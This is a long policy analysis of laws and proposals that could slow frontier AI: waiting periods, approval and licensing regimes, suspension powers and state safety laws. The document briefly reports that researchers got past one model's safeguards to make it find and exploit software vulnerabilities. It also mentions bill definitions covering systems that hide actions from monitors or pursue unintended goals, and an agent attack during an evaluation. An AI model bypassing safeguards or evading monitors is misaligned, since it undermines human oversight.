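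Amodei replies that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. That is true, but the delay matters much less if a slightly older model is already doing that work. A better defence is that the wait is only one of his five principles, and that the capability thresholds could stop a training run altogether. Critics have reason to doubt the thresholds too, because Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so case-by-case regulation could give companies "a stamp of approval" for carrying on dangerously. A fixed wait avoids that problem because no official has to judge the model, but deciding whether to extend the wait would require such a judgement.

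Opponents of regulation worry more about the officials. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure because Amodei says so little about how to restrain the people with power over AI. He also expects established companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. A wait that ended automatically would give officials little power to abuse, and Congress could limit how often they extended it. Newcomers well behind the frontier wouldn't have to wait at all. The leading company might have more reason to complain. If only models that advance the frontier must wait, a rival whose new model merely matched the leader's latest could use it immediately.

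Chinese developers would not have to wait. If they are six or seven months behind, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates, and kept their present speed, a four-month delay would erase more than half of the American lead. But ChinaTalk argues that they would slow down too, because they save time by training on American models' outputs and copying methods that American companies have already shown to work. Without this help, it estimates, they would be 13 or 14 months behind. It concludes that limiting the use of AI in AI research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Amodei also wants tighter export controls, which could make up for some of the lost time.

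A more immediate obstacle to the waiting period may be finding a sponsor. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but predicts that Anthropic will oppose strong safety bills in practice. He points out that the only federal bill the company has promoted so far, an industry draft from October, did not include those proposals. He suggests writing the law Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether the company supports it.

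## Approval before training or release, and powers to suspend a model

A waiting period usually ends automatically, but under an approval regime a developer has to wait until an authority agrees. A government can instead let developers go ahead but keep the power to suspend any model it later finds dangerous. Both arrangements allow officials to stop a frontier model, but only an approval regime holds the developer back when officials are slow or unsure.

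Four features largely determine how strict an approval regime is:

- the activity that has to wait, which can be training, use inside the company or public release
- what happens if the authority never answers
- the deadline for an answer, if there is one
- the standard of proof, meaning what someone has to show and who has to show it

American drug law shows how much the second feature matters. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies to the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency objects. But it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. If the agency made no decisions for a year, trials could still begin, but no new drug could go on sale.

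The standard of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, as they often are for AI. Suppose testers can't tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, the model stays unreleased. If the authority has to show that it is dangerous, the developer can release it. (Under SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, developers would have made this judgment themselves, so it wasn't an approval regime.)

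### Estimating the delay

Suppose a review takes 90 days, but the developer would have spent 60 of those days running its own tests anyway, so the review adds 30 days. Suppose also that the authority refuses one application in five, and that a refused developer needs another 120 days to fix the model and get it approved.

expected delay = (review time − overlap) + chance of refusal × days lost to a refusal

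(90 − 60) + 0.2 × 120 = 54 days

Developers would lose an average of 54 days, with four in five losing 30 days and one in five losing 150. If second and later applications also had a one-in-five chance of refusal, the average would rise to 60 days.

| Change to the example | Expected delay |
|---|---|
| No change | 54 days |
| The developer's own tests can't overlap with the review | 114 days |
| The review takes 60 days, all during the developer's own tests | 24 days |
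| The authority refuses half of all applications | 90 days |

How much an approval requirement slows AI depends on whether it applies to training or only to release. If only release needs approval, the developer can train its next model during the review. Models then reach the public an average of 54 days later, but new ones arrive as often as before.

If training needs approval, the delays can accumulate across model generations. If each generation takes 120 days of work, a 54-day delay before each one lengthens the cycle to 174 days and slows progress to 69 percent of its former speed. After five generations, the developer would be 270 days behind. It could save time by applying while the previous model was still in training, though the authority might not want to approve a run whose design could still change.

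### From licences to compulsory tests

Much of the debate about licensing frontier models goes back to 2023. In May of that year, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to take licences away. Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* that a government regulating models that could seriously endanger public safety would need ways to set safety standards, learn what developers were doing, and make them comply.

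One of their options for the last of these was licensing, under which a developer might need a licence to release a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. They also considered a lighter option, giving a supervisor powers to punish companies that broke the rules. They did not settle how long the regulator would have to decide on a licence or what would happen if it missed the deadline, so "licensing" in their sense could delay developers by a few days or by years.

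Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal called for licences in a September 2023 framework. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 is milder. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the act would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but only Congress could put it into effect.

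Developers would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data or the model itself on request. Nobody could release a covered model without complying. The minimum fine would be $1 million a day. Over a year that comes to $365 million, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training cost.

The text that Legisletter reproduces sets no pass mark, although Biometric Update describes the scheme as "pre-market approvals". A developer complies by taking part and supplying what the department asks for. The department would then write a report on the risks, and the developer could apparently release the model even if the report was alarming. The Act also gives no deadline for the tests. If the department took a year, a developer could argue that it had been participating the whole time and didn't have to wait for the tests to finish before releasing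 the model. The department could reply that a developer hasn't participated in a test until the test is over. If a court accepted the department's reading, the testing programme would become an approval regime without a deadline.

A similar problem arises at the start. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and nobody could take part until it had done so. Read very literally, the Act would ban new releases in the meantime. The senators presumably didn't intend this, and a sentence on the start date would fix it.

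The Act is best described as compulsory testing, with a small chance of becoming something stronger. It could also lead to licensing, because the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements, within 360 days. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Amodei went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. He wants outside experts to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. The comparison suggests a full approval regime for release, since an airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until the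 agency has certified it. But a power to "block" a release is also compatible with a system in which developers can release a model unless the government objects, and Amodei doesn't specify which he wants.

### The federal testing order of 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which rules out compulsory licences but asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models early. Officials had 60 days to design the scheme, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, and developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

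The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is not an approval regime on paper, because a developer can decline to take part and the government has no right to refuse a release. In the delay formula, the chance of refusal is zero, and a 30-day examination could take place entirely during the developer's own tests, adding no delay. The order's opening section also rejects "overly burdensome regulation", so it hardly qualifies as a slowdown policy by purpose either.

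The delay could still be longer than 30 days in practice. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that companies typically release a model to partners before the public, so the government's 30 days come before the partner stage. But Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations in April, before the order existed. If a company would have had a partner stage anyway, only the extra days can be attributed to the order.

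A voluntary scheme can also become hard to refuse. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order's licensing clause, which provides that "nothing in this section" authorises compulsory licences or clearance before release. The clause limits what officials can do under the order, but they can still act under other laws, as they did with Anthropic ten days later.

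### China's review of public AI services

China has required approval for chatbots since 2023, although the law calls it filing. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect that August, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the regulator examines the service, and the company waits for a filing number before opening it to the public.

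Much of the assessment concerns the content of the service's answers. Under a technical document from February 2024, companies were expected to test a sample of at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent. Unacceptable answers include discrimination, breaches of privacy and political content that the government wants to suppress. The test could pass a model that is very dangerous in other ways, or fail a harmless one.

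The measures exempt research and development that companies don't offer to the public in China. A company can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally while it waits for permission to release it. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023, kept working on the underlying model and announced a new version in June. It opened the chatbot to everyone on 31 August, after the measures came into force.

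The regulator also has not used the system to stop releases in general. By the end of 2024 it had cleared 302 services, 238 of them that year. Many were small applications, so the total is little guide to how long a frontier model waits for approval.

| | Activity that waits | If the authority is silent | Deadline | What someone must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 licensing proposals | Release, possibly training | Left open | Left open | The developer meets safety standards |
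| Risk Evaluation Act | Release | Release is probably lawful | None | The developer takes part in testing |
| Executive Order 14409 | None, unless the developer agrees | Release is lawful | Up to 30 days | Nothing |
| China's measures | Public release in China | The service stays closed in practice | None in the measures | The service passes security and content tests |

Only the licensing proposals could hold back training. China's system is an approval regime, but it regulates products, so it could slow frontier development only by reducing developers' sales.

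### How an approval system for crops became a moratorium

An approval regime can turn into a moratorium without any change in the law. This happened with genetically modified crops in Europe. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the European Communities, as the European Union was then called at the WTO, had stopped approving such crops. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that they had, in a ruling usually called *EC–Biotech*.

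European law allowed these approvals throughout. A company applied to one national government, which assessed the crop and, if the assessment was favourable, passed the application to the others. If another government objected, the European Commission proposed a decision to a committee of national representatives. If the committee didn't agree, the proposal went to ministers in the Council. If they failed to act within three months, the Commission had to adopt its own proposal. Legally, then, a deadlock among governments could delay an approval but not block it permanently.

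The Europeans denied that any moratorium existed. No law or formal decision had created one, and officials were still processing applications. The Europeans attributed the delays to requests for more data, changing science and the particular problems of each crop. Each of these is an ordinary reason for a review to run late, so the panel had to look at the pattern of delays across applications.

The most important evidence of intent was a public declaration in June 1999, in which Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would act to suspend new authorisations until the Union had rules for labelling and tracing genetically modified products. They could largely carry this out, because together they had 30 of the 87 votes among ministers and 26 were enough to block the required majority.

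Their votes alone couldn't explain the result, since the Commission had the power to finish the procedure. The panel examined the history of individual applications and found that the Commission had repeatedly failed to send them on to the next stage. France had also withheld its final consent for two types of oilseed rape that the Commission had cleared in 1997. Officials had meanwhile referred to a moratorium in speeches and documents. These statements fitted what had happened to the applications, though the panel didn't treat the word as proof.

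European authorities approved no new crop under the main law between October 1998 and the panel's creation in August 2003. The panel concluded that a general de facto moratorium had been in force from June 1999 to August 2003. It also examined 27 product applications individually and found undue delay in 24 of them.

Europe had broken a WTO rule that requires governments to complete approval procedures "without undue delay". The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe, or whether Europe had to accept them. It reasoned that officials worried about a crop could refuse it, attach conditions or approve it for a limited time, but could not leave applications pending while they waited for better legislation. Europe approved a type of sweetcorn in May 2004, which ended the freeze.

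An AI approval office could produce a similar freeze even if its founding law had deadlines. One late decision would be weak evidence of a freeze, because a new model might raise a new problem. The evidence would be much stronger if several developers had submitted complete applications, none had received an answer, and officials had failed to take an available next step. A minister's speech promising to hold back approvals would help show that the delay was deliberate. A lack of approvals alone wouldn't establish a freeze, since developers might not have applied.

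The moratorium also shows that development can continue when approvals stop. It slowed the spread of modified crops in Europe and probably made some research less profitable, but seed companies kept creating new ones and selling them to American farmers.

### The June 2026 halt

The first government action to take a leading AI model away from the general public used export controls rather than an approval law or an AI law. Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for general customers, had strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5, for a few trusted organisations, had fewer. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either version (Kahn, 2026).

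The directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. It did not order the company to cut off Americans, but Anthropic disabled both versions for every customer because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

The government's concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made the model find software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier releases. This account comes from Anthropic,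 an interested party, and the government's letter gave no details to compare it with.

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, and researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the filter. Anthropic had also promised the government more early access to future models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes this as removing a licence requirement in return for security commitments.

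If this counts as an approval regime, it was an unusually harsh one. The company had to stop first, the halt would have stayed in place if the government had not responded, and there was no deadline and no published standard to meet. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the language of approval. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

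The episode probably changed how companies see the voluntary testing scheme. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, reports that OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July only after a "government-mandated preview". No law required such previews for models in general, but a company that has watched a competitor lose its best product overnight has a strong reason to agree when officials ask for 30 days. If every leading developer waits for the government's reaction before releasing a model, the country has a de facto approval regime, whatever the executive order rules out. One preview is not enough to show that this has happened.

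Even supporters of government power over releases disliked the process. Two days before the directive, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported Amodei's call for such a power. Anthropic objected that the power should come from a statute, with a fair and transparent procedure and technical evidence. *Fable's Return and Fallout* doubts that governments should intervene in releases at all, because established companies could capture the process, but agrees that companies need to know the standard in advance.

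### Suspension after a finding of danger

Three proposals would give the government a defined power to stop a model. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which went to committee on 23 July with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would let the commerce secretary suspend a frontier model's development, release or use inside the company, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk".

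The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
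3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the secretary has to issue a final order with a written finding.
4. The final order lapses after 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

If the secretary used all the time available, a suspension could last 135 days before a new finding was required. For most of the first 45 days, the developer could challenge the order in court only on constitutional grounds. But if officials did nothing, the order would end and the developer could carry on, whereas under most approval regimes inaction keeps the developer from proceeding.

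The threshold for action is high but vague. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a risk can be present long before any harm occurs. A secretary could therefore argue that a model that might help with a biological weapon already qualifies, even if no harm is about to happen. A court might well reject this reading, since it makes "imminent" almost redundant.

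Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order suspending a model would also apply to modified versions of it and to any later model trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. This would stop a developer from getting around the order by using the suspended model to train a successor.

The Act also contains ordinary regulation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists published safety plans, annual audits and, for the very largest companies, continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. Developers who met these duties could train larger models without seeking approval.

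The AI Kill Switch Act includes an emergency power as well as a duty to maintain an off switch. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the emergency power as one to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is narrower in one respect, because the homeland security secretary could act only after determining that an incident "has occurred", so a frightening test result would not be enough.

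In other respects the power is broader. The incidents include unintended behaviour that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include any case in which a system hides its actions from a monitor or pursues a goal its developer didn't intend. Companies see small examples of these last two fairly often. The exception for "structured testing" would exclude many of them, and might even exclude the July attack on Hugging Face, since METR reports that OpenAI's agents were in a cyber evaluation at the time.

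A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would have no expiry date, so a company that got no answer would have to obey until the secretary lifted the order or a court intervened. The action would have to be proportionate to the incident, and a court could review whether it was.

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, which relays a Politico report. The judge could agree only if there were an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. This power is much more limited than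 the one Amodei described in June, when he wanted the government to block models that outside tests showed to be unacceptably risky.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred | Imminent threat of similar size |
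| Main target | Development, release or internal use | Running the system and access to it | Release or use |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 at a time | No limit in the text | Not reported |

Anthropic's draft would also bar every other agency or official from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It isn't clear that the Act's rule would have prevented the June directive. The government could have argued that it was keeping a sensitive technology from foreigners, a reason that doesn't depend on catastrophic risk.

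None of these bills would slow AI development on the day it passed, though investors might worry about the new power. If the commerce secretary used that power to suspend the training of a leading model, the order would be an explicit slowdown for that developer. The law and any order under it therefore need separate classifications, as do the European Commission's power to restrict a model and any use of that power. An order against one company might delay frontier AI development very little if a competitor were only a few weeks behind.

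### Whether a halt to release slows development

The June directive delayed customers' access to a finished model. It may also have delayed the next model, depending on what a developer loses when it can't release a finished one.

The most direct loss is foreign employees' access to the model, because the directive applied to them. Suppose that a third of a company's researchers are foreign nationals, that the new model makes a researcher 50 percent more productive, and that American staff keep using it. Total research output then falls by about 11 percent, which over 18 days amounts to about two days of work. The loss would be smaller if the foreign staff could switch to a slightly older model, as Anthropic's could.

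The delay from lost income is harder to estimate. If customers spent $20 million a day less because of the halt, 18 days would cost the company $360 million, or roughly three-quarters of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training cost. A company with willing investors could still start its next training run on schedule. The halt would also free the chips that had been serving customers, and the company could use them for research.

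An 18-day halt to release probably delays frontier development by days at most. Long or frequent halts would delay it more. A model that waits a year for permission may be obsolete before it earns anything, and investors who expected this would fund fewer large training runs. If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese developers save time by training on American models' outputs, keeping an American model off the market might slow those developers more than it slows the model's own developer.

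Halting internal use or development would matter more. In the earlier example, a developer's previous model does research at 80 percent of the new one's speed. A 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act that covered only internal use would delay that developer by about nine days. If the order also stopped development of the next model, the delay could be the full 45 days, or longer if that model depended on outputs the company was no longer allowed to use.

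The Kill Switch Act is harder to classify because its listed remedies apply to a system that is already running. One remedy is to stop inference. Reinforcement learning also depends on inference, so an order to stop all inference could interrupt the later stages of a model's training, even though the bill never mentions training runs.

Release dates are also poor evidence of how fast developers are moving. If Anthropic's researchers had used the new model throughout a six-month halt, the public would have seen no progress from the company for six months, but its next model might have been nearly on time.

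## Safety duties that start before training: SB 1047 and later state laws

California's SB 1047 would have imposed duties before a developer began to train a model, whereas officials can use a suspension power only after they find a danger. The bill shows how hard it can be to tell a precaution from a restriction on training. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, both houses passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

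### What the final bill required

The version of California State Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that went to the governor covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute figures every year, while the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

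As chips got cheaper, the $100 million condition would probably have mattered more than the compute figure. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26. If computing became four times cheaper, $100 million would buy 5.7 × 10^26, and a run the size of Grok 4's would fall outside the law. The agency couldn't have fixed this by lowering the compute figure, because the run would still have cost less than $100 million.

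Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse with reasonable security, taking sophisticated attackers into account
- be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly
- adopt a written safety and security protocol, including a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown
- put senior staff in charge of making sure the company followed the protocol
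- publish the protocol, with redactions where necessary, and send a copy to the attorney general
- take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks of "critical harm"

Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from conduct by a model, with little human oversight, that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count.

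A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. A developer that had let the public download its model would not have had to shut down copies held by others. The developer would have set the conditions for a shutdown in its own protocol, and officials would have had to go to court to order one. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down a customer's training run and to check the identity of anyone buying enough compute to train a covered model.

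Once the model existed, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not have released it, and could have used it internally only to train or evaluate it or to comply with the law.

The limit on internal use would apparently have required a company to keep a dangerous model out of AI research altogether, because writing code for a successor is not training or evaluating the current model. Unlike Amodei's waiting period, the limit would have applied only to dangerous models, but it would have lasted for as long as they remained dangerous.

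An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026. A senior officer would have had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after the model's first use or release, so the developer could have used or released the model before the state saw the statement.

A first violation could bring a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and later violations up to 30 percent. If that computing cost $200 million, the maximum fines would be $20 million and $60 million. These fines applied only if the violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a company that started training without a protocol and hurt nobody would probably have escaped them. But the attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction. An order to stop training until the protocol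 was ready would have been a real halt, though the company could have ended it by finishing the protocol.

### From a safety determination to a duty of care

Wiener's original bill came closer to restricting training. Under the California State Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer would have had to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, even after later modifications.

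A developer could make this determination if the new model would perform worse on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to be safe. This would have been little use to a company trying to build the world's best model. A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. The office didn't have to agree before training began, so developers were in effect approving their own training runs.

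A developer that couldn't rule out hazardous capabilities could still train the model if it took precautions similar to those in the final bill. But it had to "refrain from initiating training" if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use those capabilities to cause critical harm.

This clause was the closest SB 1047 came to a moratorium. A careful developer could begin after adopting known safeguards that reduced the risk enough, but if none existed, it would have had to wait for a scientific advance, however long that took. The developer would have made this judgment first, though a court might later have found it unreasonable.

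By June 2024 the safety determination had become a "limited duty exemption", which freed a model from the bill's other requirements. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers had to train a model to test it but could not train it until they knew it was safe. It concluded that the bill stopped them from training frontier models altogether. The Chamber was right that developers can't test a model before training it, but it exaggerated the bill's effect, since a developer without the exemption could still train a model after taking the required precautions.

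The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes this objection and explains why the committee removed the exemption. Every developer of a covered model would now have to take precautions, without having to certify in advance that its model would be harmless. The change therefore extended the bill's duties to more developers but made the bill even less like an approval regime.

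The committee also thought that the word "refrain", in the clause on releasing dangerous models, arguably required developers only to try their best not to release them, so it replaced the word with a clear prohibition. The clause on starting to train was dropped rather than reworded, and the final bill contains nothing equivalent.

| | As introduced, February 2024 | Committee's version, June | Final version, August |
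|---|---|---|---|
| Decision before training | Can the developer rule out hazardous capabilities? | None | None |
| If an unreasonable risk remains | No training and no release | No release | No release, and internal use only for training, evaluation or legal compliance |
| Standard for the safety protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Outside check | State office receives certifications | Auditor's certificate before use or release, from 2028 | Annual audit, from 2026 |

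The committee's version had one feature of an approval regime. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited private auditor before using or releasing a covered model. Slow or overbooked auditors would have delayed finished models. The final bill kept the audits but did not make release depend on them.

### Whether the final bill restricted training

A duty that a company must meet before training is a condition on training. A mining law that requires ventilation before anyone digs regulates digging as well as ventilation, because a company with no ventilation may not dig. Similarly, under SB 1047, a developer without a protocol would have broken the law by starting a training run, even if it planned to write the protocol the following week.

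The final bill also referred to a duty to take reasonable care to avoid "producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers produce models by training them, so this duty could have applied before training began. If a company's own researchers expected its next model to be able to design a new pathogen, and didn't think they could prevent its theft, reasonable care might have meant not training it. A court that read the duty this way could have restored much of the clause that legislators had removed.

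I think that outcome was possible but unlikely, because a model kept inside a well-protected laboratory might not pose an unreasonable risk. The bill would also have required courts to consider how a developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A company whose competitors were all training such models with similar safeguards could have cited them in its defence, although the comparison would not have been conclusive.

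The main argument against counting SB 1047 as a slowdown policy is that no developer would have needed anyone's consent. The attorney general would have received a copy of each developer's safety protocol but could not have rejected it, and a company with a sound protocol could have trained a model of any size. The Assembly committee emphasised that the bill neither created a licensing regime nor banned AI above a compute threshold.

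The likely delay was also small. Suppose a developer needs four months to write its first protocol and improve its security, and can do three months of this work while it prepares its chips. Its first covered run would then start a month late. It can revise the protocol for its next model in two weeks while preparing data, so that run would start on time. A compute cap, by contrast, would delay each new level of ability by more than the last.

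The bill's security duty required only "reasonable" protections, so developers could have met it without keeping out the best-funded foreign intelligence services, which are very hard to stop. Wiblin's rule requires actual security against such services, so it could be much harder to satisfy.

The final bill was ordinary regulation in its legal form, though its duties began unusually early, before training. Wiener's original version is harder to classify, because its bar on risky training would have become an explicit slowdown if a developer had wanted to train a model that no known safeguard could make acceptably safe. Neither version would have affected existing models much in 2024. The committee put the threshold at roughly ten times the compute of the most advanced models then available.

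### What each side said about slowing AI

Supporters mostly denied that they wanted to slow AI down. Wiener described the bill as putting guardrails around development, and *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), from the bill's co-sponsor Economic Security California Action, used similar language. The bill would also have started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Its sponsors probably would not have included this if they had simply wanted less AI development, though a public cluster might have done little to advance frontier AI.

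There is some evidence of a different motive. To explain why regulation was urgent, the Assembly committee quoted at length from the 2023 letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. But it used the letter as a warning about the risks and recommended risk assessments rather than a pause, so the quotation does not show that the committee wanted a pause.

Opponents objected to the bill's expected effects. After the veto, CalChamber (2024) said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" and endangered California's position as a global centre for it. That could mean that training would slow down, or that companies would move to Texas and train there at the same speed.

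Newsom (2024), *SB 1047 Veto Message*, expresses concern about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public good, but much of its argument is that the bill targeted the wrong models. Newsom wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions without considering whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

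These complaints are about thresholds, and one is that the law would have covered too little. Newsom did not claim that SB 1047 would stop training runs, and he agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols. Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

### What survived in California, New York and Illinois

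Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It kept the figure of 10^26 operations but dropped the $100 million condition. Its heaviest duties apply only to the largest companies, which must publish a "frontier AI framework" that sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. SB 53 has no list of precautions that developers must complete before training, no shutdown duty and no general bar on releasing a dangerous model.

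New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating a weaker version. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes that version to pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' competing wish for stronger guardrails. The amendment enacting the deal became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced the act's $100 million cost condition with California's definition.

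Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
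| Heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Before training | No specific duty | Large developers file a disclosure statement | Large developers file a disclosure statement |
| By the time of release | Publish a transparency report | Publish a transparency report | Publish a transparency report |
| Report a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
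| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from January 2028 |

All three laws count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning towards the threshold, so a model can cross it after pretraining has ended.

Lawyers usually describe these as transparency laws because most of the duties concern what a company tells the public or the state. A developer in New York or Illinois can publish its transparency report the same day it releases the model, so the report need not delay the release. Even the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't make release depend on passing an audit. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied and recommends improvements, and the company publishes the audit report with any necessary redactions.

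The laws also require a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. In New York and Illinois, breaking it can cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation. If a company voluntarily commits in its framework to stop training when a model reaches a certain level of hacking skill, it is legally required to stop once the model reaches that level.

That duty is weak because the company can change its framework without anyone's permission, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would mostly catch companies that broke their promises quietly. A company could still abandon its promise publicly and continue training, though embarrassment might deter it.

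Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws set a de facto national standard, since developers offer their models in all three states. For the same reason, a company can't avoid the laws just by moving its data centres to Texas.

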